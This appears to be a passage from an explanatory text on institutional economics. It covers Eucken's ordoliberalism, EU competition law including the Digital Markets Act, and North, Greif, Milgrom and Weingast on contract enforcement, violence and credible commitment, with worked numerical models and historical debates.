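Eucken set out eleven principles, which *Walter Eucken's principles of economic policy today* presents as a response to the failures of classical liberalism and socialism. Seven are constitutive, meaning they create a competitive order. The other four are regulative and correct its defects.

| Kind | Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive | Working price system | Competitive prices that no single buyer or seller controls |
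| Constitutive | Stable money | A currency whose value does not mislead people |
| Constitutive | Open markets | No public or private barriers against newcomers |
| Constitutive | Private property | Private ownership of firms, under competition |
| Constitutive | Freedom of contract | Free agreements, except those that restrict competition |
| Constitutive | Liability | Losses for those who make the decisions |
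| Constitutive | Constant policy | Rules steady enough for long-term investment |
| Regulative | Monopoly control | An office to break up or supervise monopolies |
| Regulative | Income policy | Moderately progressive taxes |
| Regulative | Correction of costs | Limits on damage to outsiders, such as pollution |
| Regulative | Abnormal supply | For example, a minimum wage where falling pay makes people work more and so pushes pay down further |

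Eucken thought that the principles worked only in combination. For instance, private property without open markets secures a monopolist's power. The list also reflects a third view of where rules come from. Wörsdörfer, in *Freiburg School of Law and Economics, Freiburg (Lehrstuhl-) Tradition*, contrasts Hayek's evolved norms with Eucken's reliance on experts, who were to work out the right economic constitution and advise governments to adopt it. Eucken's approach gives little weight to whether rules have lasted or whether everyone consents to them. Buchanan would still have asked who had agreed to Eucken's principles, even if they were good.

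### Serving customers or blocking rivals

The Freiburg School wanted competition by performance, in which, as Vanberg puts it, producers can profit only by serving consumers better. Its opposite is competition by obstruction, in which a firm gains by making it harder for rivals to serve consumers. In 1931 the German supreme court decided a case from Benrath, in Düsseldorf, that involved both. An independent filling station competed by performance when it sold petrol below the price that the big oil companies had agreed among themselves. Whenever it lowered its price, the companies undercut it at their own pumps nearby to force its price back up to theirs. The court condemned this as obstruction.

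The case also shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart, because both sides were cutting prices and drivers gained from both. The independent could profit from his low price as long as customers came, but the companies could expect to gain from theirs only if he gave in and prices rose again.

Hayek accepted the distinction between the rules of the game and play within them but drew narrower conclusions from it. He had no objection to a monopoly that lasted only because no one else served customers as well, but he objected when a monopolist used its power to keep others from trying. Eucken went further and wanted an independent office to make unavoidable monopolies behave as if they faced full competition. Hayek replied that nobody knows what prices competition would have produced, since the purpose of competition is to discover them.

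Suppose a new kind of plant costs 100 to build and has an even chance of earning nothing. Investors will break even on average only if a successful plant earns 200. An official who sees a successful plant earning twice its cost may order it to lower its prices until it earns 100. The average return is then 50, and nobody builds the next plant. Hayek's objection is strong against price control but weak against a ban on cartels, because a court can apply the ban without estimating anyone's costs. Hayek wanted the law to treat all agreements in restraint of trade as void, and to let the victims of attempts to enforce them sue for multiple damages.

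### From Freiburg to Brussels

West Germany's Act against Restraints of Competition took effect in 1958, after years of resistance from industry. It banned cartels in principle but exempted several kinds, and it did not cover mergers until 1973. *Freedom and Economic Power* argues that post-war governments never made the fundamental decision for a competitive order that Eucken had urged, and that they did too little against private power.

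The treaty that founded the European Economic Community took effect on the same day as the German act. It prohibited agreements that restrict competition and the abuse of a dominant position. Many lawyers see Freiburg's influence in these prohibitions, but the legal scholar Pinar Akman, who studied the drafting papers, concluded that the drafters cared mainly about efficiency. The resemblance to Freiburg's ideas is clearer in later judgments. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled against the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, which had used loyalty rebates to tie vitamin customers to it. The court described abuse as conduct that hinders competition by methods different from those of normal competition.

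Such cases are slow. The European Commission took almost seven years to decide, in 2017, that Google had illegally favoured its own shopping service in search results. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 is meant to avoid such delays by setting rules in advance for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that stand between businesses and their customers. A company is presumed to qualify if it meets a test of turnover or market value and runs a platform with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Gatekeepers may not, for example, rank their own products above those of rivals or stop app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. The Commission does not have to prove in each case that consumers suffered, and it can fine gatekeepers up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover for breaking the rules.

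By the start of 2026 the Commission had designated seven companies: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. In April 2025 it had fined Apple €500 million for restricting what app developers could tell their customers, and Meta €200 million for making users either pay or consent to having their personal data combined. Both companies appealed. In January 2026 Meta began offering European users a version with advertising that was less personalised. That month the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to features of its Android phones and share search data with competing search engines. The act required the Commission to evaluate it by 3 May 2026.

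The act only partly meets Hayek's standards. Its thresholds are general in form, but legislators could easily predict which firms would meet them, much as in his fingerprint example. Some of its rules are plain prohibitions, but others, such as the duty to make a system work with competitors' products, require officials to decide in detail what a company must build.

### Consumers, competitors and the state

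Critics, especially American economists and lawyers of the Chicago School, object that rules of this kind protect competitors at the expense of consumers. They argue that a large firm may lower its prices or combine two products because that suits its customers, and that a rule against doing so keeps weaker firms in business while customers pay more. The Digital Markets Act has had visible drawbacks for consumers. Apple withheld some features from European users, including one that lets them control an iPhone from a Mac, and blamed the act's requirements.

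Ordoliberals reply that they are protecting the customer's freedom to go elsewhere and the newcomer's freedom to make an offer. A customer may gain today from a price set to obstruct a rival, but lose once the rival has gone. Their reply answers the critics' objection when a firm is driving out rivals who could have served people as well or better. It does not justify protecting firms that do worse, and European judges have come to accept this. In a 2017 judgment on the chipmaker Intel, the Court of Justice said that the ban on abuse does not exist to keep less efficient competitors in the market.

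Another objection is that a state strong enough to control private power can misuse its own power. *An Austrian School View on Eucken's Ordoliberalism* asks at what point such a state becomes too big. Hayek warned that government supervision of a monopoly tends to turn into protection of it. He preferred letting some large firms keep harmful advantages to giving any authority discretion over how big a company may grow.

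Eucken answered that a state which leaves private power alone does not stay neutral for long, because powerful firms seek tariffs and privileges from it. He wanted a state strong enough to refuse these firms, with general laws and an independent monopoly office to limit what officials could do. Firms may still capture such an office, and governments may put pressure on it. In August 2025, for instance, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. A cartel ban gives officials fairly little to bargain with, since they need only show that competitors made a forbidden agreement. The Digital Markets Act gives them more, because the Commission decides which companies to investigate and what changes will satisfy it.

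## North and Greif: institutions for trade between strangers

Hayek and Eucken disagreed about how far the law should restrain private power, but both could assume that courts would enforce an ordinary sale, which traders could not do for most of history. The American economic historian Douglass North (1920–2015) thought that societies stay poor chiefly because they fail to find a cheap and effective way to enforce contracts, and he wanted to know how a few had found one.

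### Rules and players

In *An introduction to institutions and institutional change*, North (1990) defined institutions as "the humanly devised constraints that shape human interaction". They include formal rules such as constitutions and property law, informal ones such as customs and codes of conduct, and the way people enforce both. North included enforcement, which Hamlin left out of his definition of a rule, because the same law has different effects where judges are honest than where they take bribes. People may enforce a rule on themselves out of conscience, the injured party may retaliate, or a third party such as the state may step in.

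Informal rules matter even where courts work well. In *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990), North describes the legal scholar Robert Ellickson's study of Shasta County in rural California, where stray livestock damage neighbours' land. The residents almost never sued and instead settled their disputes by local custom.

North used "institutions" to mean the rules of the game and "organisations" to mean the players, including banks and universities, which everyday speech calls institutions. The distinction helps to explain why some societies put so much talent to poor use. Organisations learn whatever is profitable under the existing rules, and if piracy pays best, North remarks in *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (1992), they will invest in becoming better pirates. They also shape the rules by lobbying to change them.

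### What a deal costs

In the simplest economic models, people make every trade that would benefit both sides. The British economist Ronald Coase pointed out that this happens only if bargaining costs nothing. Suppose the tannery that pollutes a village's drinking water does 80 of damage, and a filter costs 50. If the villagers have a right to clean water, the tannery will buy the filter because compensating them would cost more. If the tannery has a right to pollute, the villagers will offer it between 50 and 80 to install the filter. Either way, the water ends up clean. But if it costs 40 to get two hundred villagers to agree and to collect their shares, they will not bargain, because they would gain at most 30 from the filter. The water will then be clean only if the law already gives them a right to clean water.

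Transaction costs are the costs of finding a trading partner, measuring what is for sale, agreeing terms and enforcing them. North put measurement first. A shopper who pays three dollars for twenty oranges wants juice, flavour and vitamin C, but she cannot see any of these in the shop. The less she can verify, the more she has to rely on the seller's promises, and the more it matters whether anyone will enforce them.

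Suppose a Flemish clothmaker would sell a bale for as little as 100 and an Italian merchant could resell it for 130, so that a trade would create a gain of 30. But the merchant has to check the cloth, pay a notary to draw up a contract for later delivery and, in one deal out of five, pursue a seller who breaks his promise. Pursuit costs 70, or 14 per deal on average. The table compares this deal with one between cousins and one at a fair that has standard measures and a court, where pursuit costs 30.

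| | Strangers | Cousins | Strangers at a fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the trade | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Checking the cloth | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| Drawing up a contract | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Pursuing defaulters, on average | 14 | 0 | 6 |
| What is left | −2 | 28 | 14 |

In the first column, the merchant would lose 2 even at the lowest price the clothmaker would accept, so they do not trade. The cloth and the customers are the same in all three columns. North argues that a society can have the skills to be rich and stay poor because most of its possible trades are like the one in the first column.

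Total transaction costs can be high even when the cost per deal is low. North and the economist John Wallis estimated that transaction costs passing through markets, such as spending on banking, law and accounting, rose from 25 per cent of American national product in 1870 to 45 per cent in 1970. An economy of specialists makes far more deals than one of self-sufficient farmers, so a large total may be a sign of success. But the total may also include the cost of useless inspections and of rules that keep newcomers out, and the aggregate figure does not separate this waste from the costs of additional trade.

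### Why cousins are not enough

North (1991) observed in *Institutions* that self-interested people usually find it worthwhile to cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly, know how the others have behaved and are few in number. A village meets all these conditions. Nobody there needs a contract to buy a pig from a neighbour, because the other villagers would know if the neighbour cheated and will still be dealing with him or her next year.

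As trade widens, these conditions fail. Twenty traders form 190 pairs, most of which a curious villager can keep track of, but two thousand traders form almost two million. A merchant gains nothing by treating a customer well if they will never meet again. At first, merchants sent relatives abroad with their goods, but a family has a limited number of reliable relatives, and they may not live where the best cloth is sold.

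Trade among strangers can also remain costly. In the bazaar of Sefrou in Morocco, which North knew from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's research, there were no published prices and weights were only partly standardised. Traders looked for regular partners and haggled over everything. A trader got ahead by knowing more than the person he was dealing with, so he had no reason to make information easier for everyone to get. Merchants at medieval European fairs also benefited from being well informed, but they could gain as well by setting up courts or paying a prince to keep bandits off the roads.

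North used the term path dependence for the way earlier rules narrow later choices. He adapted it from the economist Brian Arthur's work on competing technologies, in which an early lead can lock in an inferior design. Existing rules persist partly because new ones take a lot of work to set up. People also acquire skills that suit the existing rules, coordinate with others who follow them, and expect them to last. Those who have done well under bad rules defend them. In the nineteenth century many Latin American countries adopted versions of the United States constitution, but drifted back to centralised, bureaucratic rule of the kind Spain had practised. North thought this happened because they had copied the text without the habits and methods of enforcement that made it work.

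The example is good evidence that copying a constitution is not enough, but weaker evidence for his explanation, because the countries also differed in wealth, land ownership and much else. Path dependence is generally more useful for explaining why rules persist than for predicting when they will change, and historians who already know the outcome can nearly always find a path-dependent explanation for it.

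### Maghribis and Genoese

The trading community lies between the village and the modern court. It has too many members for everyone to deal with everyone else, but they still hear about one another. The economist Avner Greif studied one such community, the Maghribis, Jewish merchants who traded around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Their letters survived in the Geniza, a storeroom of discarded papers in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo.

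A merchant in Fustat who wanted to sell pepper in Sicily needed an agent there. The agent could keep some of the money and report that prices had been low, and the merchant, weeks away by sea, could hardly check. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued that the Maghribi traders solved this problem by forming what he called a coalition. They shared news of agents' conduct in letters, and an agent who cheated one member could expect to lose the others' business.

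Greif's *On the Origin of Distinct Institutional Trajectories* compares this with twelfth-century Genoa in a model of merchants and agents. To keep an agent honest, a merchant has to pay him enough that the job is worth more to him than what he could steal. How much the merchant has to pay depends on what happens to agents who steal.

Suppose an agent can steal 10, earns nothing while out of work, and values next season's income at 0.9 of this season's. Each season, an employed agent has a 20% chance of losing his job through no fault of his own, and an unemployed agent has a 50% chance of finding one. If new employers ignore an agent's past, a thief loses only the income from a spell of unemployment, and the merchant has to pay 6.4 a season to keep him honest. Under collective punishment, where no merchant will ever hire a thief again, a wage of about 1.2 is enough.

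Greif argues that a merchant takes part in punishing an agent who robbed a stranger because it is in his own interest. A known thief cannot expect work from other merchants, so he has less to lose by stealing again and would need a higher wage to stay honest. Each merchant therefore prefers an agent with a clean record, provided he believes that the others do too. The same belief gives him a reason to pay for news about agents. Where nobody else cares about an agent's past, that news is worthless and merchants do not collect it, so either pattern can sustain itself.

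Greif placed the Genoese in the second pattern. They relied on the law and on each merchant's own dealings with his agent. A Genoese notary's register from 1154 to 1164 contains 612 trade-related contracts, and only about 6 per cent of the money that merchants sent abroad through agents went to relatives. People may not have bothered with a notary when they dealt with family, so Greif checked the figure against a list of the Genoese in Constantinople in 1162. There relatives handled about 30 per cent, which still left most of the money with people outside the family.

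Greif (1994), in *Cultural Beliefs and the Organization of Society*, traced the difference to culture. He described the Maghribis as collectivist, meaning that they expected the whole group to respond to a wrong done to one member, and the Genoese as individualist. The Maghribi system was cheap to run but limited to a group whose members exchanged news. The Genoese system cost more at first but gave merchants a reason to develop courts and written contracts, which also work between people with no friends in common. In Greif's view, these developments helped Europe move towards impersonal exchange, or trade between people who do not know each other and may never deal again.

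### The quarrel over the letters

In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, the economist Jeremy Edwards and the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie re-examined the evidence and rejected most of Greif's account. They argued that none of his examples shows a coalition at work. They found that Maghribis used courts to enforce agreements with agents, and that some formed a network of trusted associates, much as European merchants did.

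Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, answered his critics case by case. The best-known case concerns Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem whom people suspected of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. Greif's critics took a letter to show that the accusation arose in a court of law. Greif replied that the word they read as "court", *majlis*, could mean any gathering place. Abun complained in the same letter that nobody had ever suffered such repudiation, and he wrote in another that no one would go into business with him. These complaints are strong evidence that people who had lost nothing by Abun's conduct punished him for it.

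The case of Yahya ben Musa, an agent in Tunisia, is less clear. Yaqub, a merchant in Fustat, accused him of keeping the proceeds of a sale, and Yahya complained that people who owed him money were refusing to pay. Edwards and Ogilvie thought the refusals concerned his late father's debts, whereas Greif argued that they were part of the dispute with Yaqub. Yaqub had already appealed to a court several times without result. He now asked it to repeat his claim, and threatened otherwise to denounce Yahya to Jewish communities in east and west. Greif takes this as proof that courts were weak and reputation was powerful. It also suggests that the two worked together, since Yaqub still wanted the court's support when he made his threat.

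Greif never denied that the Maghribis had courts. He says that courts publicised misconduct and helped to define it, but did little to make distant agents honest. In all the secondary works cited by his critics, Edwards and Ogilvie, he counted only four disputes with agents before Jewish courts and none before Muslim ones. They replied that the surviving papers are too biased a sample for counting. Greif pointed out that in an earlier version of their article they had used the same papers to show that Maghribis made wide use of courts.

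The comparison with Genoa has a related weakness. A notary's register consists of legal documents, while the trade papers from the Geniza are mostly private letters, in which one would expect more gossip than law. Some of the contrast may therefore reflect which documents survived. However, the Geniza also held many court papers, and these mainly concern marriages, divorces and inheritances rather than trade.

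Greif has the stronger case on reputation. News of misconduct travelled among the Maghribis, and people lost business with third parties because of it. He says he never claimed that the group was closed or that it always acted as one, so no one now defends that view, which many economists took from his work. The claim that Maghribis and Genoese differed sharply, and that this helped to shape Europe's development, is much less secure. It depends on how much weight each group gave to law and to reputation, which is hard to measure from the documents.

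### A judge with a list

Abun eventually cleared his name but, according to the historian Jessica Goldberg, still had trouble finding partners. Gossip has no procedure for establishing whether a charge is true or for closing a case. It also fails when there are so many merchants that nobody knows whom to ask. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) showed how a judge who keeps records could solve these problems without the power to compel anyone. They had in mind the fairs of Champagne, in north-eastern France, which dominated European trade around 1200. Merchants there often sold from samples and promised to deliver the rest later.

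In their model, two honest traders earn 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the victim loses β. If both cheat, or refuse to trade, each gets nothing. The payoffs have the same structure as in the example of the two neighbours who choose between trading and raiding, so in a single deal both traders will cheat.

Let α be 3 and β be 2, and let δ be how much a trader values a profit at the next fair relative to the same profit today. Suppose everyone knows how everyone else behaved last time, and a cheat's next partner cheats him in return. Cheating earns him an extra 2 today, but at the next fair he loses 2 instead of earning 1, which makes him 3 worse off. He therefore does at least as well by being honest if 3δ is at least 2, or δ is at least two thirds. This works even if the same two traders never meet again. But if people know nothing about their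 partners' past, cheating has no consequences and everyone cheats.

The judge supplies the missing knowledge in six steps:

1. Before a deal, each trader can pay a fee Q to ask whether the other has an unpaid judgment on record.
2. They make the deal, honestly or not.
3. A victim who paid for the enquiry can appeal to the judge, at a cost C.
4. If the complaint is true, the judge awards damages J.
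5. The cheat pays or refuses, and nobody can force him.
6. The judge records any unpaid judgment permanently.

Traders deal honestly with anyone who has made the enquiry and has a clean record, and refuse to deal with anyone else. Whether this holds together depends on J. Damages have to be at least α − 1, the extra profit from cheating, or they will not deter it. They have to be at least C, or victims will not bother to appeal. And they must not exceed what the cheat would lose by refusing to pay, which is all his future profits. He earns 1 − Q at each fair, and the future fairs together are worth (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) to him today. If paying damages involves no further cost, the condition is

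(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ J ≥ the larger of α − 1 and C.

With Q at 0.1, C at 0.5 and δ at 0.9, any award between 2 and 8.1 works. For a trader who comes rarely and has a δ of only 0.6, the upper limit falls to 1.35. No award is then both large enough to deter him and small enough that he would pay it, so the system protects people from regular traders but not from those who are passing through.

Honest trade can survive bad conditions if people trade often enough. In the harshest case that Milgrom and colleagues list, cheating brings seven times the profit of an honest trade, an enquiry costs a third of that honest profit, an appeal costs three times that profit, and half of any payment to the victim is lost on the way. Traders still stay honest if the discount factor δ, which is higher when they trade more often, is at least 0.9.

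A trader who checks records helps to deter people from cheating others. In the model he also has a private reason to check, because a trader who doesn't cannot appeal, and his partner, knowing this, will cheat him. When the system works, nobody cheats and the judge hears no cases, so the only running cost is Q. The record can be very short, since it need only show whether a trader has an unpaid judgment. Unlike Abun, a trader who has paid is in good standing again.

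The judge might threaten to record a false judgment unless a trader pays him a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders can resist this threat if they expect anyone who pays once to face the same demand at every fair. A trader then does better to refuse and miss one deal, and the judge loses his fee. They find it harder to prevent a cheat from bribing the judge to hide a real judgment, and do not claim to have solved this. They also assume that an honest judge always discovers the truth. The judge must also be able to recognise each trader, because a cheat who can return under a new name has no record to fear. Recognising traders is harder when they are AI agents.

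### Who judged at the fairs?

The model has fared badly as history. The 2015 column *Medieval Champagne Fairs*, on the website Naked Capitalism, states that the fairs had a public court and no private judges. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, conclude that public institutions enforced the contracts and that the fairs flourished and declined with the authorities' policies. The legal historian Emily Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, calls the story of a separate merchants' law a myth and argues that merchants had little need for such a law.

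Some details in the 1990 article fit the critics' account. Milgrom and colleagues allowed that the judge might be a local official and that the local lord might appoint him. They also wrote that the fairs controlled who came and went and imprisoned merchants caught cheating, so the fairs did not rely on reputation alone. But the organisers could not seize a merchant's goods once he had gone home, and at that point the threat of exclusion from future fairs may have mattered a good deal.

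So the Champagne fairs are not evidence that long-distance trade can do without public authority. The argument about records does not depend on the fairs. A public court can keep a list of people who have not paid, just as a private judge can, and modern credit bureaus do something similar. The model shows that such a list can keep strangers honest under stated conditions, including that they expect to return to trade.

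Milgrom and colleagues thought that states eventually took over because they could do the job more cheaply. If officials can seize a debtor's property, merchants no longer need to pay Q before every deal. North's book makes a stronger claim, that a modern economy needs coercion because voluntary enforcement alone would be too expensive. But he also warned that "If we cannot do without the state, we cannot do with it either," since those who control its force will tend to use it for themselves. He thought England had come close to a solution after 1688, when Parliament gained the upper hand over the Crown, but admitted that nobody knew how to create an impartial enforcer on purpose. In the model, a trader can refuse to pay a corrupt judge and skip a deal, because the judge has no power beyond his list. That remedy doesn't work against a ruler who can seize the trader's goods and so doesn't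 depend on his return.

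## North, Wallis and Weingast: control of violence first

North returned to the problem of the dangerous ruler in *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), written with Wallis and the political scientist Barry Weingast. They argued that economists who begin with property and contract begin too late, because a court can enforce either one only if the people who are able to fight have a reason not to. As on Buchanan's lawless island, people who can gain by seizing things put part of their effort into weapons and guards, even in years when nobody attacks.

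### Arms or grain

Economists have a simple model of life where nobody keeps the peace. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, trace it to the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, whose 1954 version had no visible influence, and to Jack Hirshleifer, who developed it from the late 1980s.

Suppose Ann and Ben each have 100 units of effort to split between farming and arms. Each unit spent on farming yields one sack of grain. They then divide the harvest in proportion to their arms, so if Ann has twice as many arms as Ben, she gets two thirds of the grain. The table shows how Ann fares if Ben puts 50 units into arms.

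| Ann's arms | Total harvest | Ann's share | Ann's grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 125 | 1/3 | 41.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 1/2 | 50 |
| 75 | 75 | 3/5 | 45 |
| 100 | 50 | 2/3 | 33.3 |

Ann does best by matching him. In general, if she puts *a* into arms and Ben puts in *b*, she gets *a*/(*a* + *b*) of a harvest of 200 − *a* − *b*, or 200*a*/(*a* + *b*) − *a*. The slope of this with respect to *a* is 200*b*/(*a* + *b*)² − 1, and she adds arms until the slope is zero. Ben faces the same choice, so *a* equals *b*, and the condition becomes 50/*a* = 1. Each therefore puts 50 into arms and ends up with 50 sacks.

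If neither had armed and they had split the harvest equally, each would have had 100 sacks. But if Ben has no arms, Ann can take the entire harvest of 199 sacks with a single unit of arms, so neither dares to disarm alone. They need not fight, because they may bargain over the shares, with each side's arms backing its claim.

When shares depend on arms, wealth and skill bring little reward. If Ann has 120 units of effort and Ben has 80, each still puts 50 into arms and gets 50 sacks. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. If each has 100 units again, but Ann grows four sacks with every unit she farms, she gives up four sacks for each unit she puts into arms, while Ben gives up only one. She therefore puts about 42 units into arms and he puts in 83. She grows 233 of the 250 sacks but keeps 83, and he gets 167. If property were secure, she would have 400 and he would have 100. Ben would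 therefore refuse a rule securing property unless he were compensated, as the thief does in Buchanan's disarmament contract.

The exact numbers depend on how much an advantage in arms is worth. Garfinkel and Skaperdas raise each side's arms to a power *m* before comparing them, and each side then spends a fraction *m*/(*m* + 1) of its resources on arms. With *m* at one quarter, Ann and Ben would arm with 20 and keep 80. Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, also considered contests that depend on the difference between the two sides' arms rather than the ratio. In such contests, one spear against none gives only a slight advantage, and *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* identifies conditions under which neither side arms.

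Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of how arms translate into shares. Countries spend far less than half of their resources on weapons. Chowdhury (2025), in *The attack‐and‐defense conflict with the gun‐and‐butter dilemma*, puts defence spending in 2022 at 2.3 per cent of GDP worldwide and 4.6 per cent in the Middle East and North Africa, which spent 3.8 per cent on education. These figures leave out private guards, locks and land left unplanted out of fear. Even so, most people today live far from the model's equilibrium, and the model does not explain how they moved away from it.

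### The bandit who stays

One way out is for somebody to become strong enough to stop everyone else from arming, as states try to do with citizens and AI developers try to do with the agents they contain. The American economist Mancur Olson argued that such a person might do this out of greed. A roving bandit takes everything he finds, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves, and peasants who expect this plant very little. A stationary bandit, who settles down and drives the others away, will want the peasants to plant again next year.

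Suppose the peasants harvest 100 sacks if he takes nothing, and one sack fewer for every percentage point of tax. At 80 per cent they grow 20 sacks and he gets 16. At 50 per cent they grow 50 and he gets 25, which is the most he can collect. He would even pay for an irrigation ditch if it cost him less than half of the extra grain. The peasants keep 25 sacks and have good reason to prefer him to the rovers, though he doesn't care about their welfare.

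A ruler's restraint lasts only while he expects to remain in power. Suppose a king owes his lenders 100, and defaulting would cost him future loans worth 20 a year. If he values next year's gains at 90 percent of this year's, those future loans are worth 180 to him and he repays. If a war threatens his throne and he values next year's gains at only half of this year's, the loans are worth 20 and he defaults. North and Weingast concluded in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that a ruler's reputation is least reliable in wartime, when he most needs to borrow. A ruler may also default when he finds other lenders. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale.

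The state has a commitment problem because a state able to protect property can also take it. Owners know this, so they invest less, even under a ruler who has so far respected their property.

### Buying peace with privileges

North, Wallis and Weingast objected that Olson's bandit has no rivals or allies. A real ruler cannot defeat every armed man in the country by himself. He depends on commanders who could unite against him, so one has to explain why they don't.

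For most of the last ten thousand years, societies have controlled violence through what North and colleagues call a limited-access order, or natural state. Two warlords, for example, would each be in danger if he disarmed first, so they keep their weapons, divide the land between them and recognise each other's right to exploit it. Each collects rents, meaning income above what he could get from his next best option. If peace makes these rents large enough, each can see that the other would lose by fighting, and so can believe his promise not to fight.

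For example, one lord may hold the only licence to sell salt, which brings him 30 a year while the roads are safe and nothing during a war. He will fight only if he expects to gain more than 30 a year from fighting. If anyone could sell salt, competition would remove most of his profit and with it his reason to keep the peace. The monopoly makes salt expensive, but it may help prevent a civil war, and abolishing it could lead to war rather than competition.

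The most valuable privilege is the right to form an organisation whose agreements the state will enforce, such as a trading company. Members of the ruling coalition keep this right to themselves. Their privileges also have to match their ability to cause trouble. When a general becomes stronger, he demands a larger share, and if the others underestimate him, fighting may break out. North and colleagues cite Biafra's war with the rest of Nigeria and Bangladesh's war with the rest of Pakistan as failures of such bargaining.

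Limited-access orders differ in which organisations they can sustain. In the most fragile, no organisation except the state survives for long. In more settled ones, organisations exist within the state. In mature ones, the elite also runs companies and other bodies outside the state's direct control.

In an open-access order, anyone who meets a few general conditions may form an organisation. Britain allowed this for companies from 1844, when founders could incorporate by registering with a government office. The state has a monopoly on force, and parties compete to control it. High profits attract new competitors, and when the government favours one industry, others have a reason to organise against that favour. A government that turned the police on its opponents would face thousands of firms, unions and associations that do not need its favour to exist. North and colleagues estimated that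 about 25 countries, with 15 per cent of the world's people, had such an order.

### Three conditions on the doorstep

Members of a ruling coalition seldom give away their advantages. According to North and colleagues, they first make their dealings with one another impersonal, for their own reasons, and only later find it worthwhile to extend the arrangement to others. Three "doorstep conditions" make this possible.

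One is the rule of law for elites. In medieval England a powerful lord could often win a land dispute because he was powerful. Henry I promised in 1100 that a landholder's heirs could inherit after a fair payment, but the law did not settle on a single form of elite landownership until the Tenures Abolition Act of 1660. By then one landowner could buy from another without having to consider the seller's connections. Owners also had a common interest in defending the law, since a judgment against one of them became a precedent against all. The law still gave lesser tenants, called copyholders, fewer rights.

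Another condition is that organisations outlive the people who run them. In the early United States, a state treasurer's accounts were legally his own. When he died or left office, the state had to audit them, and if they did not balance, it might spend years in court trying to recover its money. Once the accounts belonged to the office, people could make long-term agreements with it. Private organisations need the same permanence. A Roman emperor could dissolve any organisation at will, so none could count on lasting. North and colleagues infer that lasting public and private organisations must develop together, because each needs the other to hold it to its promises.

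The last condition is political control of all the armed forces. A country lacks this if its government needs the army's support to stay in office, or if the army chooses its own commanders. Once there is only one armed force, no rival army can restrain it, so civilians have to, chiefly by controlling its funding. In the fourteenth century fewer than one in ten ships in the English navy belonged to the king, and towns supplied many of the rest. In the 1630s Charles I demanded money instead of ships from the towns, through a tax called ship money. The dispute over whether king or Parliament should control these pooled resources helped cause the civil war.

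By the mid-eighteenth century the navy depended on money that Parliament granted and investors lent. In 1665 it had owed a single food contractor, Denis Gauden, more than £425,000, and so could not easily replace him. Later it paid several competing firms with bills they could sell at once for cash, and if it paid late, investors charged more for the next loan. The food also improved. Around 1700 no large fleet could stay at sea for much more than a month, but during the Seven Years' War a British fleet blockaded the French coast for six months.

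The navy is a favourable example because a fleet, unlike an army, cannot march on a parliament. North and Weingast thought the Crown might well have defeated Parliament if England had had a standing army. Wallis and North acknowledge that overwhelming force does not by itself turn a government from one member of the elite into a body that can discipline the rest, and they ask why elites would give up the use of violence to it. Investors could threaten to charge the navy higher interest, but that threat is weak against soldiers willing to rob them.

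North and colleagues regard the conditions as necessary but not sufficient for open access. Britain, France and the United States seem to have met them by the late eighteenth century. Britain and the United States then moved to open access between about 1800 and 1850, and France by 1880. Nobody planned the move, because no one had yet seen an open-access society.

### England after 1688

In their 1989 article, North and Weingast used England to show how a country can solve the commitment problem. The early Stuart kings forced people to lend to them. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest, then made the lenders renew the loan year after year. The Crown repaid it in 1628. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more than a million pounds of debt.

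In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, James II lost his throne to William of Orange. William now needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges who displeased him. North and Weingast argued that he kept to these limits because he had seen what happened to James and because Parliament voted him enough money to fight France.

Parliament also assigned a particular tax to each new long-term loan. From 1694 the new Bank of England managed the government's loans. If the government had stopped paying interest on its old debts, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, and the government could not easily have drawn on the rest of a current loan.

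North and Weingast argued that Parliament could not easily abuse its power as the kings had, because only the Crown could propose spending, only Parliament could grant the money, and independent courts decided disputes over property. Parliament also represented the owners of wealth, which made its promises to them believable but gave less protection to everyone else.

Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697, about 40 per cent of national product. Interest on new long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in 1731. Because the government was borrowing far more at lower rates, North and Weingast inferred that lenders had come to see it as a safer borrower.

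The evidence on interest rates has not held up well. *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt: Britain 1690-1790* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) found that rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and instability. British rates moved with Dutch ones, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. Rates had also begun to fall much earlier. *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century* (Sussman, 2022) found that the interest rate paid by the Corporation of London, the city's governing body, fell by 3.5 percentage points over the century, much as rates did elsewhere in Europe.

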